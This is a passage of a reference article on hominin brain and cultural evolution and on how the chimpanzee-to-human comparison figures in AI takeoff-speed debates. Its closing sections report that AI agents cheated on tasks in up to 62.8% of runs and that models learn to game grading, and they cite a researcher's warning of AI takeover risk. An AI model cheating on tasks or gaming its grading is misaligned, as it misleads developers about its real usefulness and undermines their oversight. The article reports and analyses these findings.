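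The pace did increase later, though. Robert Kelly, Madeline Mackie and Andrew Kandel tested whether symbolic objects seem more common after 45,000 years ago only because older ones have decayed. Colagè and d'Errico report that the three concluded the increase was real.

A mutation is an unlikely cause of the increase. By 50,000 years ago people lived from southern Africa to Asia and probably Australia, and the ancestors of some southern African foragers had been largely separate from other populations for more than 100,000 years. The living descendants of all these populations learn languages and make art. A mutation that appeared 50,000 years ago would have had to spread through all of them, although many had little contact with each other. Growing populations and more exchange between groups could have raised the output of art and tools without any change in the brain.

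### The relatives that died out

In a 2008 reply to Penn and colleagues, the psychologist Thomas Suddendorf argued that the gap between humans and other animals looks like a break partly because the species in between are extinct. The gap would have looked much smaller 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, when humans shared the planet with Neanderthals and *Homo floresiensis*. If today's apes die out too, our closest living relatives will be monkeys, and the gap will widen even if the human mind stays the same.

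Neanderthals come closest to filling the upper end of the gap. Their brains were as large as ours, and they made glue from birch bark. In Paige's comparison, their tools took 9 to 13 steps to make, with a median of 10.5, and those of pre-farming *Homo sapiens* took 7 to 15, with a median of 10. With only 6 Neanderthal sequences and 11 from *Homo sapiens*, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it was unlikely to miss one as large as the difference between either species and a chimpanzee.

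*Homo floresiensis*, a hominin just over a metre tall, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until at least 60,000 years ago. Its brain was about 420 cm³, no larger than a chimpanzee's, yet excavators found its bones in a cave with thousands of simple stone tools. Some researchers suggested that the most complete skeleton belonged to a modern human with a growth disorder, but this became very hard to defend after others found remains, about 700,000 years old, of similarly small individuals elsewhere on the island. Stone tools on Flores go back a million years, long before *Homo sapiens* existed.

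Researchers still disagree about where the species came from. If its ancestors were *Homo erectus* that shrank on the island, their brains may have lost more than half their volume while they continued to make tools. If they were an earlier hominin, their brains may never have been large. Either way, flaking stone evidently does not require a large brain. Christian (2025), in *Paranthropus boisei avait probablement la capacité de fabriquer des outils*, reports on a hand about 1.5 million years old from a hominin that had a brain of roughly 500 cm³ and could probably make tools. Kanzi the bonobo also learned to strike flakes from stones after people showed him how, though his were cruder than the earliest Oldowan flakes.

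*Homo naledi*, from the Rising Star caves in South Africa, poses a more serious challenge to the link between brain size and behaviour if its discoverers are right. It had a brain of 465 to 610 cm³ and lived around 300,000 years ago, at about the same time as the first *Homo sapiens*. Lee Berger and colleagues claimed in 2023 that it buried its dead and engraved the cave walls. Critics replied that the bodies could have settled into natural hollows and that nobody had dated the engravings. No one has found stone tools that clearly belong to the species. Tools of that age are common in southern Africa, but archaeologists usually credit them to larger-brained hominins, partly because they assume *Homo naledi* could not have made them.

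Xinhua's *South African study finds no male markers in ancient human fossils* (2026) describes a June study that tested 23 *Homo naledi* teeth, from at least 20 individuals, for a protein made from a gene on the Y chromosome and found it in none of them. If males and females were equally likely to end up in the cave, the chance that all 20 would be female is about one in a million. Berger thinks the most likely explanation is that *Homo naledi* treated dead females differently. The males might instead have lacked the gene, as some living men do, although the researchers consider it unlikely that a whole population lost it. Even if all 20 were female, that would not prove burial, because a group of females might have entered the cave alive and died there.

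These species support Suddendorf's argument to different degrees. Neanderthals show that the last large gain in brain size and toolmaking was not unique to our lineage. The small-brained species show that hominin brains and behaviour came in more combinations than the surviving species suggest, but they were probably side branches, so they can't show which stages our own ancestors passed through. The fossils don't show whether a particular ability, such as reasoning about relations between relations, arose in steps. The argument also doesn't explain why one species accomplished so much, only why the gap looks empty. If Neanderthals had survived as foragers, they would be close to us in brain size and to our own foraging ancestors in accomplishment, which would still be far short of landing on the Moon.

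The Neanderthals' extinction does not prove that they were less able. Computer models cited by Paige show that they could have disappeared without any difference in intelligence, for example because they were few and interbred with the newcomers. Suddendorf adds that humans may have helped to kill off their relatives, in which case they created part of the gap themselves.

### Modern-sized brains and recent technology

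The early *Homo sapiens* skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old, held brains within the present range of sizes. Everyone lived by foraging for about the first 96% of the time since then, and writing has existed for only about the last 2%. Nearly all technical accomplishment has come since farming began. Brains have not grown in that time, and some researchers think they have shrunk slightly, although others dispute this.

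A modern-sized brain is therefore not enough to produce modern technology. But the brains at Jebel Irhoud may have worked differently from ours. In 2018 Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz compared the insides of 20 fossil *Homo sapiens* skulls with those of living people. The oldest braincases were as large as ours but longer and lower, and the present rounded shape appeared only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Nobody knows whether the change in shape affected thinking. Even if it did, the change was complete more than 20,000 years before farming began.

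The long delay before farming also doesn't mean that technology stood still. When new skills build on old ones, as in cumulative culture, most of the growth comes late. If the stock of techniques had doubled every 30,000 years, it would have doubled ten times in the 300,000 years since Jebel Irhoud, and half of all techniques would date from the last 30,000 years. The actual rise was much steeper towards the end, so something must also have raised the growth rate.

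Several things changed at about the same time. The population has grown from probably a few million when farming began to more than eight billion now, so far more people can have ideas and specialise in one skill. Writing lets them keep more knowledge than anyone can remember. The climate also changed. In 2001 Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued that farming was impossible during the last ice age, because the climate swung too abruptly and the air held too little carbon dioxide for crops to grow well. Climate may have affected the brain too. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* notes that larger-brained species of *Homo* evolved after the main ice-age cycle lengthened, about a million years ago, from 41,000 to 100,000 years.

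The timing of early farming is some evidence against a late genetic change. People in the Middle East, China, Mexico and New Guinea began farming independently within several thousand years of one another, after tens of thousands of years with little or no contact. A new mutation for intelligence could hardly have reached them all in time, whereas the end of the ice age affected them all.

But climate can't be the whole explanation. The previous warm period began about 130,000 years ago and lasted at least as long as the present one has so far. *Homo sapiens* was already living in Africa with modern-sized brains, but archaeologists have found no sign that anyone farmed then. Those people may have been too few, or known too little about plants, or thought differently from the people who planted the first crops 11,500 years ago.

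## The comparison as an argument about AI

Within six million years of splitting from chimpanzees, the human lineage had evolved a brain about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and landed on the Moon. Some writers on AI take this as a sign that machines could also improve modestly for a long time and then very quickly. Others reply that evolution and engineering differ too much to predict one from the other. Their dispute is about takeoff speed, or how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Both sides rely on claims about apes and hominins that can be tested against biological evidence.

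### The 2008 debate

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff speed on a blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. In one, Yudkowsky imagined two observers arguing before humans existed. The first expects hominins to build on one another's ideas and leave the other apes behind. The second objects that chimpanzees share 95% of the hominins' genome, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The second observer was wrong, and Yudkowsky used the example to argue that a small difference in design can make an enormous difference in results.

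He guessed that one improvement had led to another. Understanding other minds might have helped hominins understand their own, which might have made language possible. Language would have led to politics, in which cleverness was an advantage. Such a chain could look like a jump in the fossil record even under steady selection. But nearly three million years separate the first known stone tools from the first known prepared cores, so if there was such a chain, long periods separated its steps.

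Hanson replied that hominins had kept their lead because a useful mutation can't pass from one species to another. Ideas spread between people, so an inventor's advantage soon shrinks. He attributed growth more to a society sharing what its members learn than to any exceptional mind. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and planned to use its tools to build better tools. The team lost most of its funding a few years later and never pulled ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

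Yudkowsky answered that anyone can pick up a computer mouse but nobody can install a better cortex, whereas an AI could rewrite its own design. Hanson also expected fast change. Yudkowsky notes that Hanson forecast in 1998 that machine intelligence would double the world economy in a month to a year.

The archaeology supports Hanson on where human accomplishment came from, since people had modern-sized brains for hundreds of thousands of years before they farmed. But sharing ideas takes a mind that can absorb them, and chimpanzees raised among people absorb rather few. Evidence about apes cannot settle whether one AI project could keep its improvements to itself, which the two men also disagreed about.

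### Larger brains and better algorithms

Yudkowsky made his case at greater length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, slightly more than the measured ratio of 3.4. He argues that if size were all that mattered, evolution would have produced humans much sooner, because organ size can change quickly under strong selection. He concludes that most of the difference lies in the brain's "algorithms", its methods of processing information.

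Yudkowsky next considers the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's supply. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19%, and extra thinking brought little further benefit, selection should favour a smaller brain. Hominin brains grew instead, so he infers that better algorithms had made each additional bit of brain more worthwhile, much as people may spend more on lighting after efficient bulbs make it cheaper.

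Finally, he sees no sign that later improvements took longer to evolve. By his dates, *Australopithecus* took 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which took 1.8 million years to evolve into *Homo sapiens*. If each advance had been ten times as hard as the last, the second interval should have been much longer. Selection on brains may have intensified, which would hide some of the growing difficulty. But mutations with very small advantages rarely spread, so he thinks each step must have brought a substantial benefit.

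Yudkowsky concludes from this that intelligence does not naturally become harder to improve near the human level. If blind selection made steady progress, an AI that used each gain to find the next should accelerate. He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new fissions each fission caused. A reaction dies out when k is below 1, but at 1.0006 the reactor's output doubled every two minutes.

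Culture in the illustrative model earlier has the same kind of threshold, with f + b in place of k. If a population's stock of techniques doubled every 30,000 years, it would grow by a factor of about 1.0006 per generation, the same as the reactor. The reactor doubled in two minutes because its generations averaged about a tenth of a second, while a human generation lasts 25 years. Growth can therefore be slow even after crossing a threshold. The length of each cycle matters just as much as the threshold, and AI developers can train a new model in months.

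The fossils support part of Yudkowsky's case. Püschel and colleagues found that brains grew faster within later species, so brain size shows no slowdown. Yudkowsky's inference about algorithms is weaker. Brains could also have grown because cooking made more energy available from food, or because culture gave each child more to learn. In the lighting example, these correspond to cheaper electricity and more books to read at night, neither of which requires a better bulb. The energy a large brain uses and the difficulty of giving birth to a large-headed baby could explain why brains took so long to grow.

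Yudkowsky also has to infer gains in ability from gains in reproductive success. If everyone prefers the wittiest mate, a tiny advantage in wit can bring many more children, and brains will grow even if each increase adds little useful ability. He accepts that this would weaken his inference. The measurements of brains are consistent with a large change in algorithms, but they don't show that such a change accounts for most of the gap between apes and humans.

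### A gain that happens only once

The cultural account poses another problem for this argument. If people surpassed apes by starting to accumulate knowledge, their large gain came from a change that can happen only once, and a brain better than ours might not bring a similar gain. Yudkowsky wrote out both sides of this dispute.

He concedes that the Moon landing exaggerates the power of one human brain, because there are far more humans than chimpanzees and they communicate much better. His first answer is that communication isn't enough, because chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. But learning to accumulate knowledge could be a threshold that humans have already crossed.

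The reply is that humans may have barely crossed the threshold for sharing knowledge. People pass on knowledge slowly and badly, while an AI could copy itself thousands of times and transfer whole skills. A counterargument is that the first 1% of the ability to share might be worth more than the other 99%. A thousand minds that share a little could then outperform a hundred million that share nothing, but even perfect sharing might not let a thousand minds outperform a hundred million that share a little. Yudkowsky finally cites the printing press as a counterexample, since it should have made little difference if speech had already brought nearly all the benefit.

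He is right that improvements can still matter after the threshold. In the illustrative model, a population that keeps 96% of its skills and derives 0.05 new ones from each increases its stock of skills by 1% per generation. If it kept 97%, the stock would grow by 2% and double in about 35 generations instead of 70. Retention can't exceed 100%, though, so any further acceleration would have to come from more invention or shorter generations.

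Yudkowsky is more skeptical of the idea that humans have already reached full generality, so that no mind could understand anything a person can't. Many people try to learn linear algebra and fail, and he thinks it very unlikely that humans have already passed all the important thresholds. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about possible minds, and the hominin record has no example of a mind beyond the human level.

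### What evolution selected for

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop methods of training AI with human feedback, gave the most influential reply in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that natural selection had hardly selected for skill with technology. A chimpanzee's success depends on feeding, mating and getting along with other chimpanzees. A few simple changes might therefore make chimpanzees much better at technology while doing little to help them survive or reproduce. Once hominins began living in a way that rewarded skill with technology, that skill could improve rapidly.

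AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start. If a simple change would make a product ten times better, some company will probably make that change early, so Christiano expected usefulness to rise steadily. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. Sales jump when it opens one, but only because it had neglected something obvious.

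Christiano added that knowledge helps the whole group, while selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know. A parent who teaches her own children does gain, but the argument fits chimpanzees fairly well, since Dean and colleagues saw no teaching among them.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture. He gave a 45% probability to Christiano's explanation, that selection didn't directly favour it. He gave 40% to culture being of little use to animals whose other abilities fall below the human level, and 15% to its being too complex for them to evolve. He called these numbers very rough.

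If culture is useless below some level of ability, even a developer who aimed at usefulness from the start could see a sudden gain on reaching that level. Ngo cites Lewis and Laland's work in support. If each copy of a skill succeeds 90% of the time, a chain of copying lasts about 10 steps on average, and at 95% it lasts about 20. The models in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* also give this explanation some support, since social learning takes off in them only when most of what individuals copy survives. But the two main explanations overlap, because selection won't favour culture in an animal that has no use for it.

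Ngo imagined breeding chimpanzees for culture for a few thousand years. He found it fairly plausible that they would acquire useful cultural skills, which would support Christiano's argument. Five thousand years is only about 200 chimpanzee generations, but strong selection can change a trait greatly in that time if many existing genetic variants affect it. Nobody knows how many variants affecting cultural skills chimpanzees have.

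Ngo was more doubtful that developers would notice every simple improvement, and gave this only a 30% probability. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised early neural networks in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, most AI researchers neglected the approach for years. Developers also leave a network's inner workings to an automatic procedure, which adjusts them until the network does well on a training task the developers have chosen. If the task rewards the wrong thing, useful abilities may go undeveloped, as they did in apes. Ngo concluded that Christiano's argument was plausible but far from conclusive.

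### Gradual change can still be fast

Christiano's proposed test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts, a research group, applied the same four-to-one ratio to economic history and found only two periods when output seems to have doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. One ran from 4000 to 3000 BC, and the other probably fell between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are close to guesswork. If they are roughly right, the economy's most abrupt changes came with farming and early cities, long after the human brain had reached its present size.

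Yudkowsky attacked the essay in 2021, and in the long exchange of messages that followed, he and Christiano often couldn't agree on what they were predicting. Yudkowsky's main objection was that a nearly complete technology doesn't produce nearly complete results. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world. Abilities that selection favoured for making handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be general enough for building nuclear power plants. He took this as proof that a small design change can make a brain capable in many subjects at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

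That is good evidence that such minds are possible, but weak evidence about how suddenly they appear. Larger brains, language and a very long accumulation of knowledge came between handaxes and nuclear plants, so no single hominin population went from one to the other through one change of design. We also can't test the extinct species that would show how ability changed along the way.

Christiano expected coding assistants to start out mediocre and improve gradually until they greatly sped up programming. He also expected AI eventually to double the speed of AI research, and thought the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling took half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into one year, but a shortage of chips or some other limit would stop the process first. His gradual takeoff could still leave very little time to react, and Astral Codex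 Ten reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

In the same article, Scott Alexander compares the history of brain evolution with that of AI research. If brains began evolving 500 million years ago and AI research began in 1955, seven million years of hominin evolution correspond to about one year of AI research. He rightly calls this comparison forced, since the two processes need not run at proportional speeds. He concludes that the example of chimpanzees shouldn't carry much weight.

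### Passing on what was learned

In 2022 Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, warned of a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities would suddenly extend to many new subjects while safety methods failed to keep up. He used human evolution as an example. Pope replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the human case had a special cause that AI development lacks.

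Most animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die, and only their genes pass reliably to the next generation. Once humans could hand down part of what they had learned, knowledge built up much faster than genes could change. Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion times. If only one part in 10,000 of that reaches the next generation, he calculates, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

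AI developers don't throw away learning on nearly that scale. They put most of their computing into training one large model, instead of spreading it over millions of small ones that they then delete. The model also learns from human writing, which gives it much of what earlier generations handed down. Pope therefore sees no comparable gain for AI to make by keeping learning that used to be lost. He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible if AI starts doing AI research or seeking out its own training data.

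His factor of 100,000 is unreliable because he treats one update in one brain as at least equal to a generation of natural selection. Selection acts on a whole population and, under the limit proved by Hledík and colleagues, can gain hundreds of bits per generation. He is surely right about which process is faster, since less than three generations separate the first powered flight, in 1903, from the Moon landing. But passing on knowledge didn't immediately bring rapid growth. If cumulative culture began 600,000 years ago, about 24,000 generations passed before anyone farmed.

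*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a response to Pope, objects that a trait that is unusual in modern humans need not be what first set them apart. Chihuahuas are more loyal and harmless than wolves, but their ancestors did not become chihuahuas by releasing latent loyalty or harmlessness. The children who solved the puzzle box alone are another reason to doubt Pope's argument, since their success suggests that individual ability changed too.

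Two restatements from 2025 try to avoid these problems. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that human and chimpanzee brains have mostly the same parts, so an AI might also cross an important threshold without any obvious change in its design. They offer this as a possibility, and their case that superhuman AI would be dangerous doesn't depend on it. In *Foom & Doom*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that language models are a poor guide to future AI because they learn by imitating people, while humans invented language and science with no teacher. He expects that a future system that learns more like a brain will go from unimpressive to superhuman with little further research.

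Pope's objection applies only partly to Byrnes's version, since such a system wouldn't need to inherit its knowledge. But no individual human invented language or science, and even Nicaraguan Sign Language took a community to create. A single system could match these achievements only if it did the work of a whole society.

### Predictions and the record

Some of the predictions made in these debates can now be compared with events. The figures in the table come from an October 2026 securities filing by Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, and from Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026).

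| Prediction | Record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coding assistants will improve step by step and greatly speed up programming (Christiano, 2021) | Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September |
| World output will double in four years before it doubles in one (Christiano, 2018) | Neither has happened |
| Output will stay on trend until AI suddenly transforms the world (Yudkowsky, 2021) | No transformation yet, so still untested |
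| Innovations will spread, which limits any one project's lead (Hanson, 2008) | The best models from OpenAI and Anthropic roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index |

Christiano's prediction about coding has been the most accurate. Progress came through many versions, each of which people could use before the next arrived. It was also much faster than most forecasters expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd recalls predicting that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

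Some changes were abrupt. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Steady improvement could produce such a jump if managers hand over a task only once a model is reliable enough to lead it. As with the boiling water at the start of this reference, the change can look sudden or gradual depending on which quantity is plotted.

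Yudkowsky had also expected regulation to keep useful AI off the market. According to Astral Codex Ten, he thought AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, although California had just barred them from freeways. Regulators can slow the use of AI, but they have not prevented imperfect AI from reaching the public.

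AI has not followed the path from ape to human either. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs by computer, certified the proof as correct the same month in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google also published that month, has 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models averaged 86% when they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and close variants, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Chimpanzees, by contrast, see very well but can't do algebra. There was no chimpanzee-level AI, so it makes little sense to ask how long AI took to get from there to the human level.

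### Hardware and algorithms in AI

Researchers can't separate the effects of brain size and algorithms in extinct hominins, but AI companies know how much computing they used. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

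This supports Yudkowsky's emphasis on algorithms better than anything in the hominin record does. It also supports his claim that AI can improve a great deal without waiting for new chip factories. But Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, partly because researchers need it to test their ideas. An AI that thought of improvements a thousand times as fast would still need computing power to test them.

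Algorithms have improved without needing one decisive discovery. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Developers who triple the size of a model usually triple its training data too, which takes about nine times as much computing. At that rate, they could train the larger model without extra chips after about 15 months.

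The human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, but this doesn't show that tripling the size of an AI model would repeat the human leap. A model's parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, are not equivalent to neurons, and AI models have already tripled in size many times. GPT-3 was about a hundred times as large as GPT-2, or more than four triplings. It was far more capable, but it didn't gain anything like humans' control over the world. There could still be a threshold at some larger size, but the ape comparison doesn't help predict where it is.

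### Copying, training data and selection

A trained AI can pass on everything it has learned by being copied, while every human child has to start again. Copying removes the bottleneck that Pope thinks held back other animals. It also makes it possible to train one expert and have a million identical ones the next day, which no hominin group could do. This difference from biology is a reason to expect faster progress in AI, even if the human leap was a one-time gain.

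Training data has a less certain effect. Early hominins had little worth copying, so better copying and a larger stock of knowledge had to develop together. A language model gets thousands of years of knowledge at once, which explains how it can know so much without living in a society. Once it has absorbed what people know, it has to discover new things, which inherited text alone can't supply. The mathematical results of 2026 show that AI can already make such discoveries where a computer can check the answer. Progress may be slower in subjects where each test takes months in a laboratory.

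Selection also works differently, because engineers can change many parts of a system together without waiting for a mutation to spread. Christiano's argument assumed that engineers would select for usefulness, but in practice training rewards whatever they can measure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) found that AI agents cheated on their tasks in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model. Cheating lets an agent score well without being useful, which is close to the failure Ngo described in 2020.

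Christiano doesn't regard gradual progress as safe. According to Forbes Australia, he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Steady improvement gives developers a series of weaker systems in which to find and correct that problem, but this helps only if they can do so before the next system arrives.
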